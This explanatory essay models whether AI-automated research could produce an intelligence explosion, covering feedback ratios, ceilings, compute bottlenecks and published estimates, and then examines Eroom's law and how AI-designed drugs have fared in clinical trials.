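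Real projects are more flexible than this, because researchers with almost unlimited help on some tasks would change their methods to rely less on the others. But the full ten-million-fold increase counts only if AI can do almost every task. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required effort another tenfold to allow for the experiments and equipment that research also needs.

Their estimate may be too low in another respect, because they count only how many AI researchers there would be and not how much better those researchers might become. They mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong players. One much better researcher may likewise be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. But the game also suggests that adding ordinary players helps very little, which is a reason to doubt calculations based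 only on the number of researchers.

### What happens when there is a ceiling?

Unless the formula includes a ceiling, it converts any amount of research effort into progress, even when the resulting technology could not exist. Chips are the clearest example. If chip research effort, which used to grow by 6.8% a year, now rose ten-million-fold over a decade, the formula would give about 190 years' worth of Moore's law, or 96 more doublings. A large chip, which has around 10^11 transistors today, would end up with about 10^40, far more than the roughly 10^23 atoms in a few grams of silicon.

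The results for the whole economy are less absurd. With β at 3.1, the 350 years of progress in the conservative scenario would multiply productivity about 50-fold, which no known law of physics rules out. The 790 years in the aggressive scenario would multiply it more than 7,000-fold, and it is much harder to judge whether that is possible. A single century's progress would triple productivity, and is the least likely of the three to reach a limit.

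By this calculation, therefore, rising difficulty would not prevent research from accelerating, provided that enough of the additional effort is useful. But the calculation does not show when discovery would end. If only another 150 years' worth of progress were possible, researchers in the conservative scenario would reach the end before the decade was over, and the formula would not show this.

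Progress could also slow abruptly without a ceiling, as it did in the twenty-step example when effort stopped quadrupling. If effort rose ten-million-fold over ten years and then stayed constant, with λ still at 1 and past growth at 3.5%, the first decade would bring 350 years' worth of progress, the second about 81, the third 19 and the fourth 11.

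## Do models of explosive growth assume that technology runs out quickly?

The simplest economic models of AI improving itself assume that technology never runs out, so economists have to add any limit as a separate assumption. The models describe a loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, so better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. Economists use them to find out whether progress would keep speeding up or gradually fade. In some of the models, AI improves without limit within a few years.

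### The feedback loop

Suppose AI has taken over all research on AI software, while the number of chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work a given chip can do with it. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort L is proportional to A. Chan and colleagues put this into the idea production function, which becomes:

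growth rate of A = c · A^λ · A^(−β) = c · A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

If r is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, as long as β is positive.

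Better software could also make AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. Chan and colleagues get the same formula for that case, but only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is questionable.

### Adding a ceiling

Suppose the best possible AI software is twenty doublings, or about a million times, more efficient than today's, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The total time in years is:

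(1 − 0.933^20) ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 11.2

If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before. Researchers then need about 42 years. The last doubling takes nearly four years, compared with about three months in the first case.

| Distance to the ceiling | Years at r = 1.2 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 doublings | 11.2 | 20 | 42 |
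| 30 doublings | 13.1 | 30 | 98 |
| No ceiling | infinite after 14.9 years | never infinite | never infinite |

With r at 1.2 and no ceiling, doubling times shorten so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 14.9 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Researchers expect the formula to stop fitting reality at some earlier point, but the formula can't show where.

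The ceiling determines how large the explosion gets. As with the list of twenty steps, raising the ceiling barely delays reaching it when progress is fast. Raising it by ten doublings adds less than two years at r = 1.2, but 56 years at r = 0.8. Researchers can also exhaust a field without an explosion, because even at r = 0.8 they reach the ceiling if someone keeps the computers running long enough.

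### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. They measured progress by how much less computing power it took to train a system of a given ability, and research effort by the number of people who had published papers in the field. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

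Chan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how quickly AI progress could speed up. They averaged the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before. After 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Author counts may have missed some of the growth in research effort, or more computing power may have produced some of the progress. If we keep r the same and lower λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months and 12 doublings, so the ceiling would have to be further away for the speed-up to happen.

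Computing power is a more serious problem for these estimates, because it grew quickly over the same years as the number of researchers, and some of the improvements may have depended on it. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for leading AI laboratories, and got about 1.3 by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff. But if computing power makes up two-thirds of the input to research, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips raises research effort by only about 26%. This cuts r by a factor of about three, to below 1.

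Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better ways for a model to use tools. They also count researchers without allowing that one brilliant researcher might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a model around that last possibility. The usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits the condition in two. The cost of running AI has to fall fast enough to keep enlarging the research workforce, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people do not hold up the rest of the work.

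Both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the takeover of tasks, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, 49% of draws led to an explosion. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result depends heavily on the efficiency growth rate. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

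Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, including one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The ranges in the table come from different methods, so their widths are only roughly comparable.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
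| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, so an r above 1 is little more than a reasonable guess for AI software.

### Has the acceleration already begun?

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies once AI does all AI research. While people still do much of it, better software adds less to research effort, so the feedback loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help today for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips.

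The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many test results into one scale. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r, the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1. This means research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. Progress therefore speeds up only if each new point of capability makes research more than 15% more productive.

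Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If AI had given them no help at the start, that works out at about 9% per point:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

They would have had to become about nine times as productive to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

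However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably because the AI had become much more useful to its staff. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. So the best available calculation indicates that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself when Opus 4.8 came out, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the next few models.

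### How much better could AI software get?

Davidson and Houlden's simulation has four main inputs: the initial speed-up when AI takes over AI research, the loss from having many researchers work in parallel, the distance to what they call the effective limits of software, and r. To estimate the distance to those limits, they interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. They describe the estimate as especially speculative and accept that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely.

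According to Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper, Davidson and Houlden put the chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%. These years of progress include the contribution of better and more numerous chips at recent rates. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

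A rough conversion shows how much these results depend on the ceiling. If computing power for training grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, three years of progress amount to about 12 doublings and ten years to about 39. If the ceiling were 20 doublings away, software alone could never produce ten years of progress, however high r was. The 20% therefore depends partly on guesses about how good AI software could become.

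Past progress doesn't settle the matter either. By one measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of about 700, or nine and a half doublings in efficiency, but nobody can infer from this how many more remain.

Part of AI software is already near its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient. Improving only one component of a process also has limited benefit. If two stages each use half the computing power, and AI improves one until it needs no computing power, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI starts to improve the neglected component.

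Ord lists several levels at which AI could stop improving. The best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible algorithm on the same computer. Training data might lack information about whole areas of life, and the starting system might have flaws that prevent it from going far. Ord also points out that even a perfect reasoner would still need experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. Any of these limits could end an intelligence explosion much earlier than the limits of intelligence would, though discussions often assume that it would continue until it reached those.

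Progress would slow down before the ceiling rather than stop suddenly there, as it does in the table of doublings. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), progress accelerates as long as the feedback from better AI outweighs the rate at which improvements get harder. Near a finite limit, that rate grows without bound, so it eventually outweighs any fixed amount of feedback. In Burtsev's illustrative version, the rate equals 2 divided by the remaining share of the distance to the limit, so it rises from 2 at the start to 10 when a fifth of the distance remains. If feedback had a constant strength of 10 and acted without delay, progress would speed up for the first four-fifths of the way and slow down for the rest.

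Burtsev's limit applies to one approach to building AI. A new architecture could move the limit and start another period of acceleration, much as a new field can supply good candidates after a search has run out of them.

### The time each generation takes

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build one AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. AI cannot become infinitely capable in a finite number of generations, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. It could become infinitely capable in a finite period only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that period.

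In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in which AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run can take today. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one also takes 3. Twenty doublings then take nearly eight years instead of four. Growth is still extremely fast, at 16-fold a year, but it no longer accelerates.

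Some loops are much shorter than a training run. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, though Ord doubts that this would go far if the model stayed the same. In an explosion, he expects AI progress to begin at its human-driven pace, speed up as machines take over and the generation time falls, continue at a faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off at a ceiling.

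AI could advance too fast for society to manage even if its progress did not keep accelerating. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord also shows that we cannot tell from early data how an explosion would end. Monthly growth could rise from 10% to 20% to 30%, and keep rising by ten percentage points a month, without AI capability ever becoming infinite. Yet many people would conclude from the first three figures that it would do so within a fixed time. The outcome depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, which no finite set of measurements can cover.

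The choice of measure can also make saturation look like an explosion. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. If AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in METR's test, this time would become infinite, but AI might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or being creative.

### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its computing power for research and development in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplies, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

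Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how serious this problem would be in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. The answer depends on how large experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software alone would not remove the problem, because it makes experiments and the largest training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

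If small experiments are informative enough, the shortage might not matter much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI could find better ways to do so. But some ideas work only at a large scale, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say how common they are. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a fairly strict compute bottleneck. Under one commonly used formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because they would all have to share the same chips.

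A 30-fold limit on research effort would still allow rapid progress at first. Suppose software currently doubles every 12 months, β is 0.5, and the pace jumps 30-fold and then depends only on how hard the remaining improvements are. The first doubling takes 12 days, and the first ten take about two and a half years. But a larger workforce no longer speeds up research, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and the first twenty take about 82 years.

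AI software would seem to be running out of improvements long before it actually was, as in the twenty-step example with a short burst of effort. More chips would restart progress, which they would not do at a true ceiling.

The available hardware may also limit how much better algorithms can improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms have brought larger gains on large computers than on small ones. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms eventually bring no further gains on the available computers, so AI stops improving until developers get more computing power for training. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because computers kept growing, and could find different ones if computers stopped growing.

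### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He relies partly on the fishing-out effect, which he expects to slow AI researchers too because he considers it "a feature of problems, not agents". Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a modest decline in research productivity would add up to a large one.

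The acceleration condition already includes this decline, so an explosion is still possible if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. Thorstad's main example is the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, but chips improved so much over the same period that r was about 5. If better chips had supplied researchers in proportion to chip density, along with the equipment those researchers needed, chip progress would have accelerated despite the fall in productivity.

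Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only steady, linear gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gain a similar number of Elo rating points each year while their computers improve exponentially. But Ord points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A program that gains the same number of points each year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so its progress is linear in Elo points but exponential in odds. Nobody has established which scale is right for AI in general.

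Thorstad's demand for evidence that acceleration would last is harder to answer. Diminishing returns are one of his five reasons for doubt, along with bottlenecks and physical limits, and he does not treat them as decisive by themselves. He asks for a correspondingly strong argument that AI would overcome all five until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An estimate of r from the last decade of AI research cannot provide that argument. Chan and colleagues themselves write that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

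The published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* calls the growth assumptions "undersupported", while the 2022 version called them "implausible". The milder word fits the evidence better, because the estimates of r make a period of acceleration plausible but give almost no information about whether it would last for five doublings or fifty.

### From AI software to other technology

AI software could improve explosively without the rest of technology doing the same. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms, which are all that self-improvement requires, from the broad capabilities that produce economic value. Algorithms are easy to test automatically, as are solutions to many problems in mathematics and programming, so AI could improve rapidly in these areas while making slow progress in fields where results are harder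 to test.

Even an AI system that was good at everything would get different returns from research in different fields. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, r for the US economy is about 0.32. A millionfold rise in cumulative research effort would then double productivity between six and seven times, increasing it roughly 90-fold. In AI software, with an r of 1.2, the same rise would bring about 24 doublings if there were no ceiling.

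However, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek model research sectors whose discoveries make work in other sectors more productive. Better software helps design chips, for example, and better chips run more AI researchers.

Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up absolute progress by 0.7% in that sector and 0.4% in the other. Neither sector's growth rate could rise on its own, because a 1% improvement would speed up its progress by only 0.7%. But if both sectors improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%. Since this is more than 1%, both growth rates rise.

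When the links are unequal, the four economists arrange them in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops. Burtsev finds the same pattern among AI developers that learn from one another, where the industry's research can amplify itself even if no single company's does.

Money can also connect the sectors. Cunningham and colleagues explain that more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop could sustain an acceleration even if software alone could not, but it would be slower because people have to build factories and power stations. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, likewise treats AI software as only one of three feedback loops that could speed up AI progress.

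These links make it easier for an explosion to spread, but they do not make the sectors reach their ceilings at the same time. AI software could reach its ceiling while medicine, materials and energy were still far from theirs. Researchers in those fields would then have an enormous AI workforce that grew only as fast as people added chips, and they would still have to wait for experiments, supplies and regulators. With an r of 0.32 for the whole economy, most of the rise in productivity could come long after AI software had stopped improving.

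## What has automated search returned in drug discovery?

Drug companies began to automate their search decades before AI could design a molecule, so medicine has a long record of what happens when drug candidates become easier to make and test. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. Over the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Over the same decades, the industry got fewer and fewer new drugs for the money it spent.

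### Eroom's law

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research halved about every nine years, a total fall of roughly a hundredfold. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this Eroom's law in 2012, from "Moore" spelled backwards. The fivefold fall that Bloom and colleagues found covers fewer years and adjusts for researchers' pay instead of prices.

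Drug approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year while spending on each drug rose sharply. According to Scannell's OECD essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the trend broke around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since.

The US Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* puts industry research spending in 2019 at $83 billion, about ten times the yearly figure for the 1980s after inflation. Drug approvals about doubled, so approvals per dollar fell roughly fivefold. If the old trend had continued from the mid-1980s to 2019, they would have fallen about 14-fold. This suggests some recovery, though it is small compared with the earlier fall, and Scannell notes that each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies work more on rare diseases.

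The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 53 new drugs launched in the United States in 2025, about the average for the previous five years, and reports that recent gains in clinical trial productivity did not last.

### Why new drugs became so expensive

New drugs have to compete with old ones. When a drug's patent runs out, other firms can sell it as a generic, often at about a tenth of the price, and it still works as well. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Scannell and colleagues call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since songwriters would also struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' records for almost nothing. Scannell argues that ideas for drugs in fields with good generics may be no harder to find than before, only less profitable. The difference between harder to find and less profitable matters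 less in Kortum's search model, because a candidate counts as a discovery only if it is better than the best one found so far.

Companies have therefore moved towards diseases that earlier research failed to cure, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and some cancers that have spread. They have also given up some productive methods. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s often treated patients as experimental material, which would horrify people now but may have been a very efficient way to find drugs.

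Pauly and Myers (2016), in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, offer a less gloomy explanation. The economist David Ricardo observed that when demand for grain rises, farmers start farming poorer land, so the average yield drops although no field has got worse. Similarly, growing demand for medicines makes harder projects worth attempting. Pauly and Myers estimate that the industry has met demand consistently since the late 1980s and that its rising spending per drug appears to have been profitable. But Scannell reports that the industry's financial returns have fallen since about 2000 and that it now spends more on research than it earns in profit, so demand is unlikely to be the full explanation.

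None of these causes involves a shortage of molecules. Scannell describes the number of compounds chemists could make as effectively infinite, and thinks many biological mechanisms remain unexploited.

### From target to approval

A project usually begins with a target, a protein or other part of the body's machinery that researchers believe contributes to a disease. Chemists then look for molecules that act on the target and test the best ones in cells and animals. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a June 2026 review. Human trials then go through three phases, and the table gives the FDA's general figures for them, as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

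| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 people | Safety and dose | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred patients | First evidence that it works | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Benefit and safety at scale | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

These rates multiply to about a 6% chance that a drug entering Phase 1 will get through Phase 3. Analyses of actual trials put the chance of approval nearer 10%, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026), so the FDA's rate for Phase 3 may be too low. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) gives cancer drugs less than a 5% chance of passing all three phases.

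The phases in the table add up to seven years at most, but the whole clinical process took a median of ten years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Companies need time to recruit patients, and they leave gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months in 2025.

Most of the money spent on developing drugs goes to failures. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* that developing one successful drug cost an average of $172.7 million between 2000 and 2018. The average was $515.8 million including drugs that failed, and $879.3 million after also adding the cost of tying up the money for years.

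### What would cheaper design save?

Suppose, generously, that half of the $515.8 million goes on work before the first human trial, and that half of this work consists of designing molecules. Design then makes up a quarter of the total, or about $129 million. If AI made it ten times cheaper and clinical failure rates stayed the same, the cost of an approved drug would be:

$515.8 million × (1 − 0.9 × 0.25) ≈ $400 million

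A tenfold improvement in design would therefore cut the total cost by less than a quarter. Costs doubled every nine years while Eroom's law held, so this saving would reverse a little over three years of growth. Even if everything before the first human trial became ten times cheaper, the total would fall by only 45%, reversing just under eight years of growth.

Faster design would save somewhat more than this, because companies would tie up their money for less time. But a better success rate would save money at several stages. If twice as many drugs passed Phase 2, a company would need half as many candidates for each approval, so it would spend half as much designing them, testing them in animals and taking them through the first two phases. If Phase 3 and the FDA's review account for another quarter of the cost, the cost per approved drug would fall by about $193 million, or more than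 a third, even if design were no cheaper.

IQVIA's industry report *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D* estimates that a company saves $383 million per approved drug by moving from the median Phase 2 success rate to the top quarter, while poor rates can add $821 million to the cost.

### How well the laboratory predicts the patient

To get more drugs through Phase 2, researchers have to choose better candidates beforehand. They choose using models of the disease, such as cells in a dish, a mouse with a tumour or a computer simulation. Scannell and Bosley argue that a model's predictive validity matters more than how many candidates it can screen. They define predictive validity as the correlation between the model's ranking of candidates and the ranking that would come from testing them all in people. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that gives no information.

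In one case, a tenth of all candidates would work in patients, and a candidate passes a laboratory test if it scores in the top tenth. With a single test whose correlation with the human result is 0.9, researchers have to screen 14 candidates for every one that passes and would work in patients. That number rises to 33 with two successive tests that each have a correlation of 0.7, and to 70 with three at 0.6.

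If 100 of 1,000 candidates would work, the single good test passes 100 candidates, about 71 of which work. The three weaker tests together pass only about 14 of the working candidates, because each test rejects some by mistake. A laboratory using the three weaker tests would therefore find about a fifth as many drugs, and would send more failures into human trials for each success.

The same model can be used to compare extra screening with a better test. Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work, and researchers accept only the top-scoring thousandth on a test with a correlation of 0.4. About 14% of the accepted candidates would work. If researchers screened ten times as many candidates and accepted only the top ten-thousandth, the share would rise to about 21%. If they instead improved the correlation to 0.5 without extra screening, it would rise to about 23%. With a correlation of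 only 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in screening would raise the share from 2.3% to 3%.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that this explains much of Eroom's law. Good models fall out of use because they succeed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people, the drugs became cheap generics, and companies lost interest in those diseases. Researchers were left with diseases whose models predict poorly, and a small loss of predictive validity cancelled an enormous gain in screening speed. This would be a fishing-out effect in which researchers used up the reliable models rather than the useful molecules.

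The explanation is plausible but hard to test. Nobody can give a large number of candidates to both mice and people, so estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses, as Scannell and Bosley admit. They criticise the usual "low-hanging fruit" argument as circular, since people judge how hard the remaining discoveries are by how badly research is going. Their own account is slightly circular too, because a main reason to think that Alzheimer's models predict poorly is that the drugs chosen with them fail.

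The recovery since 2010 is better evidence for it. Genetic methods have let researchers link some rare diseases and cancers to a specific genetic fault and build disease models that resemble the patients. Scannell attributes much of the increase in approvals to these diseases. Common diseases, where single genes matter less, have benefited far less.

If Scannell and Bosley are right, an AI system that only proposes more molecules would disappoint as earlier automation did, but one that better predicted how drugs would perform in people could be very valuable. Scannell expected only modest near-term gains, because AI needs good training data and the data on poorly treated diseases come from the same unreliable disease models.

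### AI-designed drugs in Phase 1 and Phase 2

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues made the first systematic count of how AI-designed drugs fared in trials, which is now mainly a historical baseline. They looked at 75 compounds from AI-focused biotech companies that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds that had finished Phase 1 succeeded, but that only four of ten succeeded in Phase 2.

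With so few trials, chance could have changed both results considerably. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 69% to 96% in Phase 1 and from 17% to 69% in Phase 2. Even the low end of the Phase 1 interval is above the historical range of 40% to 65%, but the Phase 2 interval includes rates both much worse and much better than the historical one.

Roland (2026) reports a newer and fairer comparison in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. IQVIA, a health data company, checked which drug programmes at small companies had really used AI and compared them, over the most recent three years, with programmes at similar companies that had not.

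| Phase | AI-designed drugs, to 2023 | AI-enabled programmes at small companies, latest three years | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% | 40–65% historically; substantially below 75% at similar companies |
| 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | about the same as similar companies | about 40% historically |
| 3 | no record | too few to analyse | 25–30% by the FDA's figures |

In both datasets, AI helps in Phase 1 and makes no visible difference in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review from October 2026, offers an explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, and AI seems good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient, so even a perfectly designed molecule will fail if the target has little to do with the disease.

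Selection could also explain some of the Phase 1 advantage. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out that the label "AI-discovered" covers everything from drugs where AI helped find a starting molecule to drugs where it drove the whole process, and that many of the results come from the companies themselves.

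IQVIA's vetting addresses the loose label, but not the possibility that AI companies may have chosen easier biology. If they did choose safer targets, their drugs should arguably have done better than average in Phase 2 as well, so only matching other companies there is slightly disappointing.

Passing Phase 1 doesn't guarantee that a company will keep developing a drug. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025), the developers of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, dropped it after Phase 1 even though it seemed safe.

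So AI has probably raised the hit rate for safety, by an uncertain amount, but there is no sign yet that it has raised the hit rate for effectiveness. Taken at face value, the 2024 figures imply that about 35% of AI-designed drugs would pass the first two phases, compared with 16% to 26% of drugs historically. This improvement would be useful, but it could at best roughly double the number of drugs reaching Phase 3, offsetting about nine years of decline under Eroom's law, and failures in Phase 3 could still eliminate the gain.

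### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that the work from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug took about 18 months. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers then found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

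*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the next trial, in which researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients stayed on their usual treatment. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Side effects included liver toxicity and diarrhoea.

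A gap of almost 119 millilitres is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. It also lasted only twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that gets worse over years.

A much better test began in September 2026, when the first patient in a Phase 3 trial took rentosertib. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, the plan is for about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with a year of treatment and a placebo group. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial's registry entry. Even if they are good, rentosertib will have to compete with other drugs. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2026) lists three approved drugs that slow the disease.

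People usually cite evidence like Insilico's 18 months to argue that drug candidates are becoming cheaper. A shorter design stage presumably costs less, but the figure doesn't measure cost, covers only one drug, and leaves out the final safety tests in animals. Even if all the work before human trials took 18 months instead of three to six years, clinical development would still take ten years, so the whole process would shrink from 13 to 16 years to about 11 and a half. That would be welcome, but it would not lead to a large increase in new medicines.

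### The first approval, and the failures

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis that blocks a protein called TYK2. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

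Zasocitinib looks like a very good drug, but whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Nimbus Therapeutics found it by combining machine learning with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research has said that he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound from 2020. If the FDA approves it, that will be good evidence that computers can improve the search for molecules. It will be almost no evidence that AI can find new biology, because the drug's target was already known.

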